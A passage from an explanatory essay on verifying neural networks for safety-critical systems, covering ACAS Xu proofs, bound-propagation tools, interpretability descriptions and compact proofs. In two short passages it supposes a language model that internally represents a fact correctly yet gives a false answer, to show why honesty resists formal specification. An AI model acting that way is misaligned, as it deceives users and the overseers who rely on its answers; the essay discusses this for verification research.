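The two failures had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining. A programmer would look for the faulty part after a failed test, but they could not, because the counterexample identifies an input but not where in the network the error arises.

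Property 2 failed in 35 of the 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Here the written property was wrong, and people had to judge that, because proof can verify a network against a property but can't validate the property itself.

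### Faster proofs by bound propagation

Most of the best tools now use bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values each node can output, layer by layer. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the toy network returns its input exactly, so that y − x = 0 for every x between −2 and 1. The first hidden node's output, t₁, lies between 0 and 1, and the second's, t₂, lies between 0 and 2, so y = t₁ − t₂ lies between −2 and 1. Since x also lies between −2 and 1, these bounds prove only that y − x is between −3 and 3.

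The result is true but useless, because the calculation has lost track of the fact that both nodes depend on the same x. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, keep that connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For this range of inputs, the lines are:

x ≤ t₁ ≤ (x + 2)/3

−x ≤ t₂ ≤ 2(1 − x)/3

Then y − x is at most (x + 2)/3 − (−x) − x = (x + 2)/3, which is never more than 1. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of −2. The range was −3 to 3 and is now −2 to 1.

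The tool then splits the problem at x = 0. For positive x, the first node's output is exactly x and the second's is 0. For negative x, the outputs are 0 and −x. In both cases y = x, which completes the proof. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound. It is fast partly because a graphics processor can bound many pieces at once.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools have come. The organisers ran 13 tools on shared benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Close behind it was Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 139 the property held and in 47 it failed. (There are more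 problems than in 2017 because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks.)

So an engineer who retrains the ACAS Xu networks can repeat every one of these proofs in at most six hours. That partly makes up for one of the losses from the missing design levels, since cheap proofs matter less if nobody can tell which ones a change affects. The wider results from α,β-CROWN are more mixed:

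| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties | 139 held, 47 failed |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for a range of rephrasings | 418 held, 662 failed |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | Prediction stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 held, 17 failed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to a photograph | 123 held, 77 unsettled |
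| Traffic sign recogniser | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to a photograph | 36 failed, 9 unsettled |
| Large photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 held |

The difficulty of a proof doesn't depend only on the network's size. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds of the properties tested on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply the values of nodes by one another, and straight-line bounds are looser for these products than for a ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and recognised about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly. Language models have billions of parameters and far more layers.

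### Can engineers trust the tools?

A verifier is itself a program and may have bugs. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer the organisers scored as incorrect. The winner gave one, while a new tool gave 955 because of a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples.

Wrong counterexamples are easy to catch, since anyone can run the network on the input. A false claim that a property holds is harder to catch, and the organisers accept a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and this benchmark would be unlikely to reveal a mistake because its designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.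 Two of the benchmarks include problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another source of error. The mathematics of most verifiers assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error in Reluplex and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee a correct result. Researchers are making progress on these technical problems, but it is harder for the engineer to decide what to ask the tool to prove.

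### Properties that nobody wrote down

Property 5 corresponds to the requirement from the start of the V, that the advisory is "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had to turn this sentence into inequalities, which cover much less than the sentence does. The intruder must be between 250 and 400 feet away and between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left, and its course must be within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite to the drone's. The proof doesn't apply if the course is one degree further off, although a reader of the original sentence would expect a strong right turn there too. The proof also covers only one of the 45 networks, the one used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation has already been lost.

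The ten properties together leave large gaps. None of them applies to an intruder 1,000 feet away, unless the loss of vertical separation is still 100 seconds off. A network could satisfy all ten and still advise a turn towards every intruder at that distance. A proof shows that C ⊆ R′, where R′ is the set of behaviours the written formulas permit. The engineer also needs R′ ⊆ R, which depends on people having thought of everything that matters.

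Requirements for conventional software have the same weakness, but reviewers can also start from the code, which is how they would find the workshop routine. A verifier works only from the formulas. If training had produced an unintended function that responds to intruders at 1,000 feet, no proof of the ten properties would reveal it.

### Keeping a conventional backup

Unlike most networks, ACAS Xu has an original table that gives a right answer for every grid point, so an engineer can ask whether the network agrees with the table everywhere instead of choosing ten situations. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores how to compress the table into networks while keeping the system safe and certifiable. In the proposed hybrid design, which Pagetti (2023) worked on and describes, a "safety net" serves as a backup where the networks do not reproduce the table well.

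Engineers could use formal proof to determine where the backup is needed. For each cell of the grid, a verifier would try to prove that the network's advisory at every point in the cell matches the table's advisory at one of the corners. The system would use the network in cells where the proof succeeded and look up the advisory in a stored portion of the table for the rest. The engineers could then trust the whole system without understanding the network, provided that the ordinary software that switches between the network and the table is correct.

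Whether this saves memory depends on how often the proofs fail. The single large network that Julian and colleagues trained chose differently from the table in about 2% of situations. Storing 2% of a 2-gigabyte table would take 40 megabytes, well within their 120-megabyte limit, not counting the record of which rows are stored. In practice the share stored would be higher, because one bad point makes the proof fail for a whole cell.

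The grid partly substitutes for a design level by breaking one huge check into many small ones, whose results together imply that the system agrees with the table. But it divides the input space rather than the network, which is practical only when there are few inputs. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs. An object detector in the 2026 competition takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, which is 8,112 numbers, and cutting the range of each number in half would give 2⁸¹¹² cells.

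### Requirements with no formula

A pedestrian detector has no table to compare with, and even stating the property to be proved is hard. A formal requirement would need a formula that is true of exactly those arrays of pixel values that show a pedestrian. A computer could evaluate this formula on any photograph, so the formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. An engineer who had it would need the network only to save time or, as with ACAS Xu, memory.

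Researchers usually prove robustness instead. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer. For the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph could move up or down by one step out of 255. Such a proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images, far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. The proof doesn't cover a pedestrian in another coat, or the same pedestrian a step further to the left. In one benchmark the "camera" moved, but in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimetre.

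A more ambitious approach puts an image-generating network in front of the one being verified. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark's designers attached an image generator whose inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. This lets engineers write properties about positions and headings instead of pixels, and α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 such properties. The proofs hold for every image the generator can produce. If it can't produce a wet taxiway at night, the proofs don't cover that case, and the generator has no design that engineers could check for such omissions.

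Requirements about conduct are even harder to express as a formula. The competition's closest example is the sentence classifier, one version of which deals with people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. To build the benchmark, researchers took a sentence, generated rephrasings, and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and other ways of asking the question may lie outside it. The classifier also only recognises the question, so a proof about it doesn't show that the chatbot will answer truthfully.

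No formula over inputs and outputs alone can express the requirement to "be honest". Suppose two models give the same false answer to the same question. One represents the fact incorrectly, while the other represents it correctly but gives the false answer anyway. Only the second is dishonest. A formal statement of honesty would therefore have to refer to what the model represents as true, which would require an account of what some of the network's internal values mean.

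## What would a description recovered from a network need in order to serve as a design level?

Nobody writes down before training what a network's internal values will mean, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards by studying the trained network's computations. To replace a missing design level, a description recovered this way would have to help engineers show that the network meets its requirements, and there is reason to doubt that it could.

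### The circularity objection

A design specifies what a program should do, whereas a recovered description records what the network does, including its faults. A network therefore always passes a comparison with an accurate description of itself. For example, the toy network should return its input, but in the faulty version, training produced a plus sign instead of a minus, so the network turns −2 into 2. This matches the accurate description "removes minus signs" but violates the requirement.

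When code doesn't match its design, reviewers normally presume the code is wrong and change it, but when a network doesn't match the description recovered from it, the researcher changes the description. Comparing the network with its description can therefore reveal mistakes in the description, but never a fault in the network.

The objection holds for comparing the network with its description (C ⊆ D), but the refinement argument also depends on comparing the description with the requirements (D ⊆ R). The requirements come from people's needs and a hazard analysis, so checking the description against them isn't circular. A reviewer who sees "removes minus signs" beside "returns its input" can spot the fault without running a test.

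How much this helps depends on the description. A complete copy of the weights would be as hard to check against the requirements as the draft aviation standard's model description. A description such as "returns some number" is true of every network, so nothing about the requirements follows from it. Using the requirements themselves as the description doesn't help either, because showing C ⊆ D is then the same task as showing C ⊆ R. A useful description leaves out enough detail to make D ⊆ R easy to check, but keeps enough for D ⊆ R to be true.

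### Designs recovered from aircraft software

Software engineers have long had to deal with programs that have no usable design documents. *Reverse engineering and design recovery* (Chikofsky and Cross, 1990) defines reverse engineering as working back from a finished system to more abstract descriptions of it, and design recovery as the part of this work that looks for a design. Georgia Tech's *Reverse Engineering and Design Recovery* lists recovering lost information and detecting side effects among the goals of reverse engineering. According to teaching material from the University of Washington, the recovered design may not be the original one, and recovering a design is much harder than making one. A trained network has no original design, so researchers can only look for structure latent in the weights.

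DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed developers to regenerate missing or inadequate documents by reverse engineering. After several companies proposed this, a group of regulators called the Certification Authorities Software Team set out its concerns in a position paper, CAST-18. Rierson and Lingberg (2003) stressed in *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects* that the process has to assure that the software works as intended, not merely generate documents.

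The American aviation regulator later sponsored a study of the practice, *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), which surveyed the industry and received 162 replies about software. Of the respondents, 40% had worked on at least one project that used reverse engineering. Developers reported that the authorities had initially rejected fewer than 5% of such projects, although 18% of the people who approve software said they reject all of them. The regulator accepted one such product, a library that supports Ada programs, up to Level A on the Boeing 787. Romanski's company did the reverse engineering for that library, so the study is not independent of the method it recommends. Still, the approval shows that regulators have accepted recovered documents for the most critical software.

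Romanski and his co-authors give the same answer to the circularity objection as the refinement argument does. Engineers who derive requirements from code can show that the requirements represent the code faithfully, but not that the functions are complete, correct or wanted. So a subject matter expert, someone who knows how the finished system should behave, has to check the recovered requirements. For a mathematical library, the expert would know how accurate the tangent function must be near 90 degrees, where its value grows without limit. If the engineers find behaviour that nobody asked for, they refer it to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.

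Romanski and colleagues also want to prohibit recovered requirements that merely paraphrase the code line by line, because someone can write them without understanding what the code is for. For a neural network, the same rule would exclude a description that only copies the weights. They look for signs of understanding, such as a different way of representing the function, or reasons that connect one level with the next.

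The aviation precedent gives less reason to think anyone can recover such a description from a network. Romanski and colleagues recommend a process in which an expert on the source code, possibly the person who wrote it, resolves inconsistencies. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a network's weights. Programmers also divide code into named functions, which provide clues to the design even when the documents are missing.

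### What the description has to contain

The first requirement is faithfulness. The network must do what the description permits on every input it may meet in operation, because a single exception breaks C ⊆ D. Researchers are still far from this for language models. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that tools for reading a model's internal values did not help AI agents predict its behaviour.

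A description can be accurate and still leave something out. "The first hidden node passes on positive numbers" is true of both versions of the toy network, but the fault only affects negative numbers. If a description correctly explains 95% of a large network's nodes, the other 5% may still contain an unintended function. A description can be complete without explaining every node if a researcher proves that the unexplained nodes together never change the output by more than a stated amount, which the engineer can then allow for.

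The description must also divide the network into parts and state their interfaces: where in the network each value is, what it means, what range it can have, and which other parts use it. These parts and interfaces reduce the work of checking, as they did for the five-part program. A description whose parts all influence one another in unstated ways would not reduce that work.

Finally, the description has to be simple enough for someone to check against the requirements. A proof tool might manage thousands of precise statements about numbers, but a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" has no formula, so people have to do the checking and need a description they can understand. A million faithful statements about individual nodes would be no easier for them to review than the weights. If a reviewer instead reads that one part of a pedestrian detector responds to the stripes of a zebra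 crossing, they can ask what happens when someone crosses elsewhere.

### How small errors add up

A network's parts rarely compute anything exactly, so a description in terms of distances or speeds will usually be approximate. Suppose a requirement states that a network must warn the pilot whenever two aircraft will be less than 500 feet apart in ten seconds' time. A researcher recovers this description:

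- Part A gives the present distance between the aircraft.
- Part B gives the amount by which the distance will shrink in ten seconds.
- Part C subtracts B's number from A's, and warns if the result is below 550 feet.

As written, the description refines the requirement, with 50 feet to spare. The researcher then measures each part and finds that its result is never more than 20 feet from what the description gives for the same inputs. That sounds safe, but consider this encounter:

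| Quantity | According to the description | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Present distance | 900 feet | 920 feet |
| Shrinkage in ten seconds | 405 feet | 385 feet |
| Predicted distance | 495 feet | 555 feet |
| Warning | Yes | No |

A's number is 20 feet too high and B's is 20 feet too low, so subtracting them correctly would give 535 feet. C adds its own error of 20 feet and gets 555. All three parts are within their tolerance, but the total error is 60 feet, and the network gives no warning when it should.

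The remedy is to include the tolerances in the description. A reviewer can then add them up, see that 60 feet is more than 50, and reject the argument before anyone finds the dangerous encounter. If the researcher could show that no part is ever more than 16 feet off, the total error would be at most 48 feet and the argument would work. That limit must hold in every encounter, because parts with a small average error could still all have their largest errors in the same rare one.

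Simple addition works here only because each part passes on earlier errors without enlarging them. If part B multiplies the closing speed by ten seconds, an error of 2 feet per second in the speed becomes an error of 20 feet. Ten steps that each double the error they receive will multiply it by 1,024. In a comparison of tests for interpretability posted on the Alignment Forum, Erik Jenner and colleagues give the example of a simulated double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. If the program uses 64-bit numbers and the description uses 32-bit numbers, each step matches closely, but the two eventually give completely different results.

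### Testing a description by swapping internal values

Outputs alone can't show whether a description of a network's internals is faithful. A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and give the same answer either way. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses such a network to explain interchange interventions, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run into another.

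Suppose the proposed description is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S, then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, S is 4 and the answer is 9. For the input 4, 5, 6, S is 9 and the answer is 15. If the researcher works through 1, 3, 5 again but replaces S with its value from the second input, the answer is 9 + 5 = 14.

The researcher then does the same thing in the network. Suppose the hidden node that might hold S is L3. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5, 6, records the value of L3, and puts that value into L3 during a run on 1, 3, 5. The value doesn't have to be 9, since the network may represent the sum in some other way. The output is what counts:

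| Output after the swap | What L3 could hold |
|---|---|
| 14 | The sum of the first two numbers |
| 12 | The sum of the last two numbers, or the first number alone |
| 15 | The total of all three |
| 9 | Nothing that affects the answer |

An output of 12 is ambiguous because 1 + 11 and 4 + 3 + 5 both equal 12, so researchers repeat the experiment with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the predicted output. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can give perfect answers in ordinary use and still score badly on this measure, which means it solves the task in a different way from the one described.

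*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, a researcher changes some values inside the network, lets it run, and translates its new state into the simple model's terms. In the other, the researcher translates the change first and makes it in the simple model. Geiger and colleagues want to exclude "just-so" stories, plausible accounts that have nothing to do with how a network works. They are optimistic because researchers can measure and change every value in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

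This is better evidence for a design level than matching outputs because it also tests whether the parts do their described jobs. Engineers could then rely on the description when they check parts separately. But the usual experiments cover only a sample of the possible swaps, so even a perfect score does not prove that the description is correct.

### Causal scrubbing and what the tests miss

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a related test. The researcher makes swaps that should have no effect if the description is right, then checks whether the network still performs as well as before.

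Suppose a network receives three numbers and, according to a description of it, answers "yes" if the first or second is greater than 3. In this description, one part of the network checks the first number, another checks the second, and a third is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so a researcher can take the first part's value from the run on (8, 0, 4) and use it in the run on (5, 6, 7). The irrelevant part can receive its value from any input. If the first part actually checks whether the number is greater than 6, some of these swaps will change the network's answers and its performance will fall.

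Other researchers often test whether a part matters by setting its value to zero. Redwood Research prefers to substitute the value the part has on other inputs, because the claim being tested is usually that the part carries no relevant information. The part may never be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero could disrupt the network for unrelated reasons.

An appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes how to score the result as a percentage of the network's performance, where 0% is its loss with shuffled labels and 100% is its normal loss. If the loss is 0.2 normally, 1.2 with shuffled labels and 0.3 after the swaps, the description recovers (1.2 − 0.3) ÷ (1.2 − 0.2) = 90% of the performance. An engineer would still need to know whether the missing 10% is, for example, a slight inaccuracy everywhere or a complete failure in one rare and dangerous situation.

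Jenner and colleagues compared interchange interventions and causal scrubbing with Jenner's own proposal, which checks each step of the network against the matching step of the description. Each method accepts some descriptions that another rejects:

| Test | What the researcher compares | A bad description that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions | Final outputs, after matching changes to the network and the description | One with invented parts that never affect the output |
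| Causal scrubbing | Average performance, before and after swaps that should not matter | One that keeps all the information everywhere, or whose errors cancel out |
| Step-by-step consistency | Each step of the network with the matching step of the description | One that leaves out a duplicate mechanism |

A description that keeps every detail of the network passes causal scrubbing because it allows no swaps, which leaves nothing to test. This is the same problem as copying the weights, so researchers have to judge simplicity separately. The appendix says that more specific explanations are better, other things being equal, but leaves open how to define specificity.

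A complete description must include every copy of a duplicated mechanism. If a network computes a warning in two places and averages the results, a description that mentions only one still predicts the network's outputs correctly, but an engineer who uses it to repair a fault will fix one copy and leave the other. If there are three copies and the network uses the majority result, changing any one copy has no effect, and a researcher who swaps one value at a time could conclude that none of them matters. Jenner and colleagues therefore recommend changing several values at once.

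### Many valid descriptions of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network has only one description that passes the usual tests. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three nodes each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, which always give the same answers but differ in their intermediate steps. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either.

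The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, pieces of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each node in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could hold its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every interchange intervention, including matches for both algorithms.

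When the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity.

These networks are tiny and XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so it isn't surprising that many descriptions fit. The number of circuits also reflects a weak test for completeness. A circuit can pass by computing XOR on its own, even if the full network also uses other parts, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests should account for the parts left out. But the problem may persist in larger networks. In one that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

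### When the translation does the work

To test a description, a researcher has to know where its values are in the network. A value is often spread over many nodes, so researchers use a map that translates all the numbers in a layer into new variables. One group of these variables might hold the value S from the adding example. The researcher swaps that group and translates the layer back. Most studies restrict the map to linear functions, such as rotations, which make each new variable a weighted sum of the layer's numbers. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

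Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, in the sense that researchers normally test. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as sentences and digital images do.
- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer, so no layer loses information.
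- In every layer, there is some set of values that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The adding network shows why this is possible. Suppose it adds the first two numbers first, and a researcher wants to show that it adds the last two first. The layer still contains full information about the input, so a complicated enough map can compute all three numbers from it and add the last two itself. After the swap, the map can set the layer to values that make the network output 12, as the false description predicts. The result then looks like evidence that the network adds the last two numbers first, although the map did that addition.

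Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then uses it to choose the answer. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched the model perfectly, even for untrained models with random weights that couldn't do the task. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

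Researchers can detect an overly powerful map by testing it on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained such a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised the training names. Researchers can also apply their whole method to a network with random weights. If they "recover" the algorithm there too, their result for the trained network is not evidence that it learned the algorithm.

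Allowing only linear maps does not fully solve the problem, because some networks seem to represent some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. For verification, engineers can at least count the map as part of the description. A short algorithm whose map is a large neural network is not a simple description, because that network has no design either.

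### Does it matter which description engineers use?

One good description is enough for a requirement about outputs. The refinement argument holds for that description even if others would also work, just as a second proof doesn't make a theorem less certain. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

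This holds only if each description is faithful for all the inputs that matter. Two descriptions may fit every case researchers have tried but differ on other inputs, where at least one of them must be wrong. Engineers can use these differences to choose which inputs to test next.

The choice of description also matters when a requirement concerns the steps between input and output. Suppose an engineer converts the adding network to run on hardware that can't store any number above 10. With the input 6, 5, −4, the answer is 7. If the network adds the first two numbers first, it has to store 11, and the calculation fails. If it adds the last two first, it stores only 1. A description with either order predicts the same answer for the original network, but only the one that matches the order the network uses correctly predicts whether the converted network will work. Engineers also need the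 right description to switch off a function or limit their rechecks after a change, because they need to know which weights perform each function.

Honesty is a requirement of this kind, because it depends on what a language model represents as true when it gives a false answer. A sufficiently flexible map could compute the true answer itself, so it might seem to find that answer inside the model even if the model doesn't represent it.

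## Has a complete, checkable description been recovered from any small network?

Researchers have come closest with networks that learn small mathematical tasks. The requirement for such a task is an exact formula, so a description of the network is easy to compare with it. A computer can often also check the description by running the network on every possible input.

### Addition on a clock face

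The best-known case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock, because 9 + 7 = 16 and 16 − 12 = 4. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers that had learned modular addition on a "clock" with 113 hours. The training examples contained only sums and answers, so the networks could have used any method that worked. The networks had learned to turn numbers into angles and add by rotation.

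On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 480 degrees, or one full turn plus 120 degrees, which is the position of 4. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with identities such as:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

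The right answer, 4, scores 1, the highest possible value, but its neighbours score nearly as high, with 5 scoring 0.87. The network therefore repeats the calculation with several sets of angles, or frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight of them. If a second set uses 150 degrees per hour, 4 again scores 1, but 5 now scores −0.87. When the network adds the two scores, 4 gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

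Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and internal values, and by removing chosen frequencies. These networks memorise their training examples first and only much later, and rather suddenly, get new sums right. The analysis also showed that the parts that perform the rotation grow gradually before that jump, which tests had missed because the networks were still getting most new sums wrong.

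They wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm, but Zhong and colleagues later found a different method, the "pizza" algorithm, in similar networks that always give the two numbers equal weight. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a network averages the two positions on the clock face. The average of 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8, at 240 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 480 degrees, which is 4 again. This fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 9 and 3, because their average is the centre of the clock and has no direction. Yip and colleagues found that the network compensates with extra frequencies, each twice one of the main ones. With the angles doubled, 9 and 3 point the same way.

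Changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. An engineer who retrains a network therefore can't assume the old description still applies, even if the new network gives the same answers.

### How the middle layer doubles an angle

Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the network's middle layer, but not how its nodes turn the inputs into the outputs. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. In V-model terms, this work provided an interface and a complete set of unit tests but no unit design. Yip and colleagues object that a list of all the outputs is no simpler than the layer itself, and becomes impossible to compile when there are many more inputs.

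They therefore opened up the layer in a network that adds on a 59-hour clock. It has 512 nodes, and most of them respond almost entirely to a single frequency. Each node also has its own angle φ, which shifts its input, and the weights that leave the node contain a shift of almost exactly 2φ. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Together these facts suggest a familiar piece of mathematics, in which one finds the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each node supplies one rectangle, and the total approximates this integral over all angles φ from −π to π:

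∫ ReLU[cos(θ/2 + φ)] × cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ)

Here θ is the angle of the correct sum and γ is the angle of a possible answer. Apart from the factor of ⅔, the right-hand side is the score from the clock method, so this explains how simple nodes can double an angle. Yip and colleagues report that the account holds for another 150 networks.

The description made it possible to calculate an upper limit on the layer's error for all inputs at once, using the standard formula for how far a set of rectangles can differ from the area under a curve. The work this takes grows with the number of weights, whereas the work of trying every input grows with the number of weights times the number of inputs. But the paper counts such a limit as meaningful if the possible error is less than 100% of the layer's average output. That is enough to support the description, though an engineer who has to add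 up tolerances would need a much tighter limit.

Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) studies a network so simple that a formula gives weights that solve the task. The trained weights resembled the formula's but were quite noisy. Yip and colleagues reply that this resemblance doesn't establish that the trained network uses the same algorithm.

### Turning a description into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and used a description to prove how often a network is right. They trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to report the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has about 8,300 parameters, fewer than any of the ACAS Xu networks. On average, they are right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

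The description has two main parts. The first gives each number a weight, which grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one. The second copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the list 10, 20, 30, 31, the output is about 77% "31" and 23% "30", with almost nothing from the rest, so the network's answer is 31. The order of the list hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 versions of a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. The most basic version runs the network on every list. Others use the description to skip most of the computation. Because the network takes a weighted average, if it is right on certain simple lists, it must also be right on a more complicated one. To cover the list 50, 12, 31, 47, the program keeps the largest number and the last one, and checks lists that contain at most one other number,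 such as 50, 12, 12, 47 and 50, 31, 31, 47. These simple lists also cover many other complicated lists.

| Proof | What it uses from the description | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simpler lists only | The division into parts, and the unimportance of order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups of simpler lists | Also how the weights grow with the numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

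Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, but it leaves about 790,000 lists unproved, although the network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Some of the loss comes from how a program combines uncertain quantities. An earlier form of the third proof took the worst case of two quantities separately, even though both depended on the same number, and guaranteed only 35% accuracy. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks whose weights fitted the description more closely.

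The main obstacle was small errors with no known pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified the calculation of the weights as a whole, the error was small. But when they simplified each step separately and assumed that the leftover errors would combine in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Unlike the three small errors in the earlier aircraft warning example, these errors mostly don't add up, but nobody can explain why without doing the full calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

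Compact proofs solve a problem with causal scrubbing, which can't penalise a description for being too detailed. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability results, they measure both accuracy and simplicity. A description that copies the weights gives a good guarantee but needs a very long proof, while the short proof from a vague description guarantees almost nothing.

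### A proof that exposed incomplete descriptions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to examine two rival descriptions in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Given two rearrangements of five objects, their main networks had learned to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues had extended the rotation account of modular addition to tasks like this in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Stander and colleagues later studied the same kind of network and concluded that it used a different algorithm.

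Wu and colleagues could not get a meaningful guarantee from either description. They then found structure in the weights that both groups had overlooked, and used it to write a description that combined the two. The resulting proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The other networks had the same task and architecture but did not get this guarantee, so each new network needs its own proof.

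Their checking program builds an idealised network from the description and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. It then calculates how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts an answer as proved only if that difference is too small to change which answer scores highest. A false description can therefore weaken the guarantee but not invalidate it, so an assessor could accept a proof of this kind without relying on whoever recovered the description.

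### From 10 parameters to 432

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has published a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks in the family ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of these networks.

The smallest handles lists of two and has 10 parameters. ARC built a perfect version by hand, in which the two hidden nodes end up holding:

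first node = ReLU(second number − first number)

second node = ReLU(first number − second number)

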